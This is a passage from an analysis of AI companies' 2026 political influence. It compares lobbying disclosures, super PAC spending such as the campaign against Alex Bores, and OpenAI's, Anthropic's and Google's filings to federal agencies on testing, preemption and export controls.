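*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. But the three companies' own second-quarter figures in The Next Web add up to $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less, so POGO seems to be using a broader count, possibly one that includes outside firms' fees.

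The Albanian outlet 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) also fits this explanation. It put the three companies' third-quarter total at nearly $6 million, and subtracting the same $1.7 million from POGO's figure gives $5.8 million.

That total also limits how much each company could have spent. According to 24 Orë, all three set records, so each must have spent more than it did in the second quarter. If the total was just under $6 million, Anthropic spent between about $2 million and $3.5 million, and OpenAI between $1.2 million and $2.8 million. Meta spent $5.9 million over the same three months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

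### What the companies lobbied about

The issue lists are more informative than the totals. Axios selected the topics below from the companies' reports for the first half of 2026, and the full lists are longer.

| Company | Topics |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defense Department procurement, "acceptable use policy," supply chain risk, export controls, energy and permitting, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, health care |
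| OpenAI | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, privacy |
| Google | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Meta | Children's online safety, privacy, encryption, cross-border data flows, copyright, chips, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Microsoft | AI in education, tax, digital trade, children's online safety, software patents, cloud computing, copyright |

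Only Anthropic's list has an item clearly about frontier safety, although Axios reports that all the major labs were following the government's work on AI safety standards. Meta's "AI transparency" item could mean published safety plans or labels on AI-generated pictures.

Much of Anthropic's new lobbying was about its own dealings with the government. Early in 2026 the company was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude in classified settings, which explains the entries on procurement and acceptable use. In the quarter when the export control directive restricted its newest models, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Commerce imposed the export controls, but it also includes CAISI, which tests models, so readers can't tell from a report that lists only "Commerce" which subject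 the lobbyists went there to discuss.

Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter, while it faced lawsuits and bills over children's safety on its social networks. Issue One accuses Meta of trying to insert legal immunity for child safety claims into Senate negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act. Meta's large lobbying budget is therefore weak evidence of interest in frontier models.

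By contrast, OpenAI's list is short and mostly commercial. It includes copyright because authors, publishers and musicians are suing AI companies over training data. The companies' opponents on copyright also lobby. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and ASCAP, a composers' group, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. Both groups' fees count toward the $130 million total for AI lobbying, so that figure does not measure the influence of AI developers alone.

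### Trade associations

Companies also lobby through trade associations, to which they pay dues. Google and Meta belong to two of the main technology associations, TechNet and NetChoice. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One. Their combined spending was less than a tenth of Meta's own.

Trade associations vary widely in how much they spend on lobbying. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, has reported $1.4 billion of lobbying since 2007, the most in LegiList's ranking. The Data Center Coalition is much smaller, but its spending rose from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, as local opposition to data centers grew.

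An association's lobbying spending is hard to assign to its members. The Act requires an association to name any member that pays more than $5,000 in a quarter toward its lobbying and also takes an active part in planning or directing it, but exempts members that the association already lists publicly. A membership list shows who paid dues, but not who asked for a particular position. Adding company and association totals can also count the same money twice, since a company's total can include the share of its dues that went to lobbying, which the association reports too.

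An association's members can disagree with the position they help pay for. A company in Anthropic's position on the Massachusetts bill may be paying dues that fund lobbying against a bill it wants. Lobbying through an association can also suit a company that would rather not oppose a popular safety bill under its own name. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart unless the company publicly breaks with its association.

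An association's lobbying total may reveal little about its work. NetChoice, for example, regularly sues states over laws that regulate technology companies, and the Act does not count spending on lawsuits as lobbying.

### State and EU registers

Each state has its own lobbying register, and the rules differ so much that the same campaign would leave a different trace in each.

| Register | How often | Money | What else it covers |
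|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Every quarter | One total, rounded to $10,000 | Issues, bills, chambers and agencies |
| California | Every quarter | Payments to employees, outside firms and others, listed separately | Bills and agency actions |
| New York | Every two months for lobbyists, twice a year for clients | Pay and expenses | Bills and the offices that lobbyists approached, including local governments |
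| Illinois | Twice a month | Spending on officials, such as meals and gifts | Who lobbies for whom |
| Massachusetts | Twice a year | Pay and expenses | Bills and the position on each |
| European Union | Once a year | A range of costs | EU laws and policies of interest |

California's lobbying rules cover attempts to persuade the governor to sign or veto a bill, as well as work in the legislature. Companies list payments to outside firms separately, so a reader can avoid counting those fees twice. But as in Washington, the reports list bills without showing whether the company supported or opposed them.

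New York's figures can include lobbying of New York City and other local governments. A company's New York total may therefore rise because of a city contract, even if its lobbying on the RAISE Act hasn't changed.

In Illinois, lobbyists report what they spend on officials but not their own pay and fees, so a company could hire several expensive lobbyists to work on the state's frontier AI law and report almost no spending. Witness slips, short forms on which anyone can tell a legislative committee whether they support or oppose a bill, are more useful. Unlike the federal report, a witness slip records the filer's position but not spending.

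Massachusetts comes closest to recording what the federal form leaves out, because lobbyists there must state their position on each bill. But the register is slow, and reports for the second half of 2026 are not due until January. They should show whether lobbyists for the other frontier developers opposed the Massachusetts bill or stayed officially neutral.

Organizations must join the EU's Transparency Register to get certain kinds of access, such as meetings with European Commissioners, but no general law penalizes those that stay out. Companies declare their yearly lobbying costs as a range, such as €300,000 to €399,999, and the published figure can be more than a year old. The costs include public campaigns and events aimed at the EU's institutions, which the US Act's definition mostly leaves out. They exclude lobbying of national governments, even though those governments vote on EU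 laws. The European Commission also publishes the date and subject of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which the US system has no equivalent for.

Adding the registers together would not give a company's total spending. Suppose a company spends $2 million on lobbying in Washington and $500,000 in Sacramento. If it uses the federal Act's definition of lobbying, it reports $2 million to Congress and $500,000 to California, and the sum is right. If it uses the tax code's definition, its federal report already includes the California work and shows $2.5 million. Adding the California report then gives $3 million, which counts the $500,000 twice. The EU figure is also a range in euros and covers a different year.

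Comparisons across registers have the same weakness. A company that appears to spend more in Brussels than in Sacramento may be reporting its conferences in Brussels but not in Sacramento. Comparisons are safest within a single register, between companies that use the same method, or for one company over time.

### What spending says about preferences

Rising lobbying spending is a fair sign that a company is paying more attention to government. Anthropic's reported spending rose as the government became its customer, its opponent in court and the regulator of its exports. OpenAI reported record quarterly spending in the quarter when the government delayed its latest model.

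Spending also affects how many issues a company can follow. Alphabet paid for 111 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta for 86, according to Issue One. A company with that many lobbyists can follow bills on child safety, copyright, chips and frontier models at once, while a smaller company has to choose among them. Anthropic hires lobbyists with ties to both parties. It has paid Acquia Group and Continental Strategy, two firms founded by Republican lobbyists, nearly $1 million since 2023, and it retains two firms aligned with Democrats.

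Critics of this spending object most to the access it gives companies. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies across the economy "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives." But a company can use that access to ask for stricter rules as easily as weaker ones, and you can't tell much about its aims from the lobbying firm it hires. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 30 lobbyists at firms that worked for two or more of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, even though those clients disagree about AI law.

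Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." The registers cannot support that claim because they do not record whether spending is for or against regulation, and POGO reported in the same article that some of the companies favor more oversight. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic was using fear to capture regulators. Anthropic's lobbying budget is equally consistent with both accounts.

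In the earlier example, the strict federal bill would hurt firm A, which wanted weak rules, as much as it would help firm B. A therefore has as much reason to spend money to defeat the bill as B has to pass it. If both hired the same number of lobbyists and contacted the same committees, their LD-2 reports would be identical.

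## What election spending shows

Unlike lobbying reports, election records show which side the spender took. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who its donors are and which candidates it is spending to elect or defeat. Spending against a bill's sponsor is better evidence than a general statement about regulation, because it costs money and makes enemies. But a candidate takes positions on hundreds of subjects, and donors don't have to explain why they gave.

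### Who pays for what

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through two rival national networks and a handful of state committees.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity as donors.

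Public First formed to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead its nonprofit, Public First Action, which is tied to three super PACs. 501(c)(4) nonprofits like this one can keep their donors secret, but Anthropic announced its gifts of $20 million in February and $20 million in July.

| Group | Known donors | Where it spends | What it wants |
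|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans, Lonsdale, Perplexity | Mostly races for Congress | One national framework |
| Public First | Anthropic (for work other than elections), its chief executive Dario Amodei | Mostly races for Congress | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | California legislature | Friendlier state legislators |
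| Meta's other committees | Meta | State races, including in Texas and Illinois | Friendlier state legislators |
| Guardrails Alliance | Current and former OpenAI employees, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner | The Bores race in New York | To counter Leading the Future |

The groups' own fundraising totals may not be fully reliable. Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story that discloses Anthropic's financial support for NPR, put the figure at just over $75 million in July. Part of the gap is probably money that donors had promised but not paid. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

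### Company money and personal money

OpenAI said in June that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded committee. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, told staff in a February memo that it would not make donations like Anthropic's, and told CNN that it wanted to keep control of its political spending. After employees challenged Lehane in May about Leading the Future, the company said that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for it, Inc. (2026) reported.

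Transformer disputes this account, reporting that one of the super PAC's operatives described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say." If that is right, Brockman's gift is evidence about the company as well as about him. But OpenAI employees have also donated to the other side. Carson told CNBC that Public First had received donations from them, and Guardrails Alliance says it has too.

Anthropic's case is nearly the reverse, because it gave openly but restricted how its money could be used. Anthropic (2026) said in July that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had described the first gift in February as money to back candidates. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because money for one purpose frees up money for another. Carson says Public First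 raised $30 million before Anthropic gave anything. If it had planned to spend half of that on public education, Anthropic's $20 million could cover that work and free the $15 million for elections.

Amodei's own $1 million, by contrast, went to Public First's super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

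Meta and Google gave company money directly to committees that back state candidates. Neither Microsoft nor xAI appears on CNBC's list of the main donors.

Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on election spending, treats all these donors as one industry operation that drowns out the public. That may be a fair complaint about money in politics, but adding Anthropic's gifts to Andreessen's can't show which rules the industry wants. The group also lists OpenAI as a donor, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement.

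### Congress or the states

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats this election cycle, according to a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, which Stan cites. No comparable final figure exists for state races, because each state collects its own filings. The best comparison is from mid-August. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that the AI groups had by then spent $55.5 million on federal races, while more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state races. State races therefore received roughly a quarter of the total.

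The money could reach a larger share of voters in state races. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that committees funded by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by the spring, or about $1.1 million per race. Excluding one very expensive contest in Manhattan, the AI super PACs averaged about $0.8 million per seat in Congress, where districts are larger and advertising has to reach more people.

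Leading the Future's focus on Congress fits its stated wish for a national law. Its spokesperson told Jenkins that balancing protection and innovation is very hard "on a state-by-state basis." Meta's and Google's spending suggests they expect state legislatures to keep making rules whatever Congress does. But those legislatures also write laws on children's safety, privacy and data centers, which matter to Meta at least as much as rules for frontier models. Neither Meta nor Google replied to Jenkins's questions.

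The ads seldom help explain the motive for the spending. Jenkins reports that most of the 175 or so ads in a library compiled by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, do not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on it, as Gober presumably knew. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment to defeat China.

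The Florida governor's race shows that a group's support for a candidate can reveal little about the rules it wants. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help the Republican Byron Donalds. Public First, a rival network, also ran ads for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. The two networks disagree about preemption, so at least one either misjudged Donalds's views or backed him for another reason.

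### The campaign against Alex Bores

Spending against a candidate can be more revealing. The clearest case is Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan.

Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores by February, when Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000 on the other side, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June 23 vote the sums were far larger:

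| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8.1 million |
| Public First | For Bores | About $15 million |
| You Can Push Back, the committee of crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $285,000 |

Bores's supporters therefore outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Other totals for the race depend on which groups they include. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from the two main networks, and NPR counts more than $29 million from AI and technology groups.

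Unusually, some of the ads were about AI law. In an early one, Leading the Future's Democratic arm warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. The network also called Bores a tool of Anthropic. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, said Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were trying to buy Bores a seat (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Carson replied that the fight was between two philosophical movements, each with wealthy supporters. Larsen said he got involved because of what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who want regulation.

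Bores finished second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Before the vote, Carson said that he was comfortable with Lasher and that "we win either way."

The race is fairly specific evidence of which rules Leading the Future will accept. The network opposed the RAISE Act as Bores first wrote it, but accepted the law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, after she had pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the penalties. CNBC attributes the $8 million campaign largely to Bores's push for the stronger version. If the network accepted the law because it found the terms tolerable, and not because it had lost, then the strictest rules it would accept are at least as strict as the final law but weaker than the original bill.

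The group's argument that AI policy belongs in Washington does not explain its campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. If it objected only to states writing the rules, it had little reason to keep him out. It may have opposed his kind of rule at any level of government, or it may have feared that, as the author of a state law, he would vote against overriding it.

Lasher's case complicates both explanations. Lasher co-sponsored the same act, had much the same record on AI and would vote on the same federal bills, but did not face the same attacks. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that these super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates. That would explain why the network attacked the bill's best-known author and largely ignored a co-sponsor. Bores also thinks the aim was to make an example of him.

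The message may not have worked. NPR concluded that the heavy advertising mostly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's loss. The article also reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate contest while attacking AI super PACs.

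### The November results

The networks entered the general election having lost few primaries, but a group can build such a record by backing favorites. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by early July, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of 18 competitive races.

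The AI groups became more cautious after the primaries. Five days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank when the campaign ended.

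Its most expensive effort in a competitive general election race failed. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Citing a Fortune tally of the closest races, Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, although the tally included Republicans that Public First itself had supported.

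*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so Republicans on either side of the AI argument were running in a bad year for their party. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night, but people usually vote against data centers because of electricity bills, water and noise, so these results show little about their views on safety rules for frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

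### Employees' gifts in Massachusetts

Employees' donations are far smaller. In August 2026, while Massachusetts legislators were negotiating AI rules that Anthropic supported, the company's employees donated almost $10,000 to House Speaker Ron Mariano and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee (State House News Service, *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000*, 2026). By late October, the employees' donations to candidates and political committees in the state had passed $64,000 (Beale, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, 2026).

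The recipients are more informative than the amounts. The Senate bill Anthropic backed must also pass the House, where Mariano and Michlewitz are among the most powerful members. Gifts to them at that time look like an attempt to help the bill pass.

Anthropic employees' gifts to Massachusetts politicians may not have been the company's idea. People who want strict AI rules are more likely than most to take a job at Anthropic, and they may have given unprompted. Some may live in Massachusetts and give to its politicians anyway. The state's campaign finance filings are public, and a cluster of similar gifts on the same day would suggest that someone had organized them, but wouldn't show who.

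If Brockman's $25 million counts as OpenAI's money, these gifts should count as Anthropic's. The comparison is inexact because Brockman helps run OpenAI and gave several hundred times as much.

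## What companies tell federal agencies

Federal agencies often ask the public for advice before they act, and companies reply in writing. These replies, called comment filings, show what a company asked for and the reasons it gave, which lobbying reports leave out. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that proposes a binding rule must consider the comments before it issues the final version, but an agency that only requests information can read the answers and take no action.

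In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) requested information for an AI Action Plan, a set of policies for keeping the US ahead in AI. It received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. NITRD (2025), a federal office that coordinates computing research, published them in April. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the same request by the March 15 deadline, which makes their answers easier to compare than most.

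### The March 2025 filings

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for "relief" from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. A single office, or "front door," at the Commerce Department, perhaps a remade AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI), would test models on secure federal premises, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies that took part would win government contracts more easily and get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security."

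The trade would have been voluntary for companies but binding on states. OpenAI endorsed the general principle that developers should follow safety standards and be held accountable when they don't, but its concrete plan included no published safety plan, incident reports or audits. In March 2025 the proposal would not have removed any existing duty, because no state yet had a safety law for frontier developers. The one state measure OpenAI named, California's SB 1047, had been vetoed six months earlier. OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that states might pass. The figure of 781 overstates the threat, since only about 150 state AI bills became law in 2025.

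The White House could not grant the main request because preemption would take an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Fortune (2025) contrasted the request with Altman's years of calling for AI regulation. Some outsiders welcomed it. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), the law professor Oliver Roberts argued that California could end up dictating AI policy for the whole country. He also warned that Congress would struggle to define "AI" and to decide which state laws to displace. One option he described would bar states from regulating frontier models and set no federal standard. OpenAI's plan would have come close to that, since its federal framework was voluntary.

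Anthropic (2025) began with testing, asking the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, hire specialists, give testers classified computing facilities and develop national security evaluations for any powerful model, foreign or domestic. Part of its evidence was that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development, which Anthropic had checked in voluntary exercises with the US and UK institutes. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious.

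Anthropic went further than OpenAI toward mandatory testing. It wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. But it wanted the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence first, and it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

In its summary of its filing, Google said it wanted regulation to be based on the risks of particular applications and to build on existing rules. Like OpenAI, it wanted federal preemption.

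| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary federal testing through one Commerce Department office | More federal capacity to test; compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks | Risk-based rules for applications, built on existing regulation |
| State laws | Relief from state bills, with preemption for companies that take part | No request | Preemption of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI |
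| Chip exports | Put more countries in the most favored group and drop caps on computing power | Cover more chips, allow fewer unlicensed orders and spend more on enforcement | Protect security while letting US companies sell abroad |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | No request | Preserve access to data for "fair learning" |

The companies disagreed most sharply about export controls. A January 2025 rule had sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one. Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. It also wanted controls on the H20, a chip designed for sale to China. Tighter rules would probably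 cost Anthropic less than they would cost Google, which sells cloud services abroad, so these requests reflect commercial interests as well as views about security.

Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That put it at odds with Meta, which was publishing its weights for anyone to download. In a filing to the Commerce Department a year earlier, Meta (2024) had argued that openness produces safer products. According to The Decoder's summary, Meta said that closed models often seem secure only because their flaws go unnoticed for longer, and that US limits would let other countries take the lead. Meta also wanted developers to decide for themselves how openly to release a model, which would leave the power to block a release with them.

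Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that develops safety practices for the leading developers. The Forum sent its *FMF Response* (2025) to OSTP on March 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are also members, so its joint filings are likely to contain what all of them can accept, which makes them a poor guide to what Microsoft alone would choose.

The difference over preemption shows more about the safety rules each company wants. OpenAI and Google asked an administration that disliked state AI laws to override them, and Anthropic did not. Not asking for preemption is weaker evidence than opposing it, but a few months later Anthropic opposed the attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

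### How the requests changed

The wording of a request for information affects the answers. In September 2025 OSTP (2025) asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI, a question that invites complaints about old rules and leaves little room to propose new ones. OpenAI (2025) mostly emphasized energy and infrastructure in its reply, but that doesn't show that the company had lost interest in safety testing. When officials updating the government's AI research plan asked for ideas about research that spring, Google, Anthropic, IBM and Amazon asked for research funding, a role in standards and partnerships with government, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025).

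Requests on copyright shifted toward leaving the issue to the courts. In March, OpenAI wanted the administration to monitor lawsuits over training data and weigh in on them. Whitford (2025) reported in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue* that by October, groups on both sides of the dispute were telling the White House that courts should settle whether training is fair use. Both sides may have preferred the courts because each expected to win there. At least one organization still wanted the administration to help bring about a precedent sooner.

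When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed its sections on infrastructure, government use of AI and safety testing, and noted that many recommendations reflected its own filing. It still wanted stricter export controls and called for transparency standards for AI developers.

OpenAI changed its requests more. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued in July 2026 that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with CAISI at the center. Under his proposal, the companies that build these systems would have to undergo outside audits, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and keep their systems secure. Lehane, who had also signed the March 2025 filing, now praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws and wanted other states to copy them until Congress acted.

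Existing state laws explain much of this change. By then the three states already required developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois also required an audit. Endorsing these duties committed OpenAI to little beyond what it already had to do. Lehane also praised Illinois for requiring "independent verification of key disclosures," which describes a compliance audit rather than an independent evaluation.

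Lehane did not include testing in the list of requirements on companies. He wrote that the federal government should lead testing, but did not say whether a developer could refuse to take part or what would happen to a model that did badly. The proposal is therefore compatible with a CAISI that can compel tests and with one that tests only by agreement.

In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department's testers at the center of the system and the states kept out of technical reviews. In 2025 it also sought protection from state liability rules. In 2026 Lehane wanted to prevent harm instead of "relying primarily on accountability afterward." This wording is milder and could be only an argument for testing, but it may also be an argument for limiting liability.

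### Testing before release in 2026

By the time Lehane wrote, companies were dealing with federal testers directly. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that included voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the White House then arranged a meeting with AI companies to discuss what the benchmarks should look like. The companies were thus helping to design the tests for their own models. This is partly unavoidable because developers know their models best, but it gives them a say in what counts as a dangerous result.

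*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The government also acted without a company's consent. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. A company may still call its participation in testing voluntary, but the department running the tests can also take a model off the market.

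The episode was awkward for Anthropic, which in 2025 had asked for tougher export controls on chips and certain model weights to keep advanced AI from America's adversaries. The directive instead barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's finished products, which shows how little control a company has over the way officials use a broad power it argued for.

Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk. On March 26, federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. A dispute with one part of the executive branch can harm a developer's dealings with the others.

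OpenAI responded to the events of June by asking for clearer procedures. Lehane could understand why officials were testing models before the framework was complete, but he wanted a "consistent and repeatable approach" and rejected an "undefined federal process" as firmly as a patchwork of state laws. The administration had aimed to finish the framework by early August. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely the framework follows what the companies wanted.

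### Expertise and voluntary duties

Companies say they prefer federal agencies mainly for the agencies' expertise. Lehane argued that no state could fully replicate the federal government's resources and access, and Anthropic's request for classified facilities is consistent with that argument. The argument is sound, but it explains only why a company would want federal officials to do the testing.

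Critics suspect that the companies favor federal agencies because the agencies ask so little of them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. It saw the agreements as a sign that the industry had persuaded the government to let company experts lead, and contrasted them with the fight much of the industry put up against SB 1047.

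The two motives lead to different positions on compulsory testing. A company that cares only about expertise should accept compulsory testing by the same experts. Anthropic accepted it in principle in 2025, though on a condition that left the timing open. That year OpenAI insisted that participation be "purely voluntary" and asked for preemption in exchange. Neither condition would make the testers more competent, so expertise alone cannot explain OpenAI's request. Its 2026 position leaves the matter unsettled.

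*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives a broader explanation of how safety arguments can hold off regulation. It argues that AI companies present safety evaluations as rigorous enough for their own voluntary commitments, in which a company promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. When a government considers binding rules, the companies call the same evaluations "nascent," or too immature to legislate on. OpenAI did so in a 2023 filing that urged the government to help develop better evaluations. According to the paper, further research then becomes the policy priority, and voluntary rules last longer.

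Yew and Judge reach this conclusion by reading company documents alongside laws and regulations. Their method shows that the argument serves companies' interests, but not that anyone makes it for that reason, and they don't claim that evaluations are useless. The two descriptions of evaluations can both be true, since a test may be good enough to catch an obviously dangerous model but too crude to prove that a model is safe. The sensible rule then would require developers to run the tests and report the results, without setting a pass mark. A company that opposed even this rule by arguing that the science is young would fit Yew and Judge's account much better than one that opposed only the pass mark.

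In its 2025 filing, Anthropic asked the government to build testing capacity before deciding whether to compel tests. This may be a sensible order of work or a way to postpone the decision. The policies Anthropic supports once the capacity exists will be better evidence of its motive than the filing.

Many policy experts worry about weak rules for similar reasons. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The paper defines regulatory capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, although public debate often treats that as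 the main danger. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would require little change from them and force rivals to catch up. OpenAI's 2026 list of duties fits that description fairly well, although those duties were also state law by then.

These opinions came from a small sample of experts in January and February 2024, before any US state had a frontier safety law. Most did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic and describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

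The events of 2026 weaken the idea that companies go to agencies only for leniency. The Commerce Department imposed a heavier restriction on Anthropic than any state has imposed on a frontier developer. Companies that kept supporting federal testing after June probably valued expertise, a single set of procedures or good relations with a government that could hurt them. Lehane's emphasis on timelines and consistency suggests that predictability mattered a good deal to OpenAI.

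### How much the comments count

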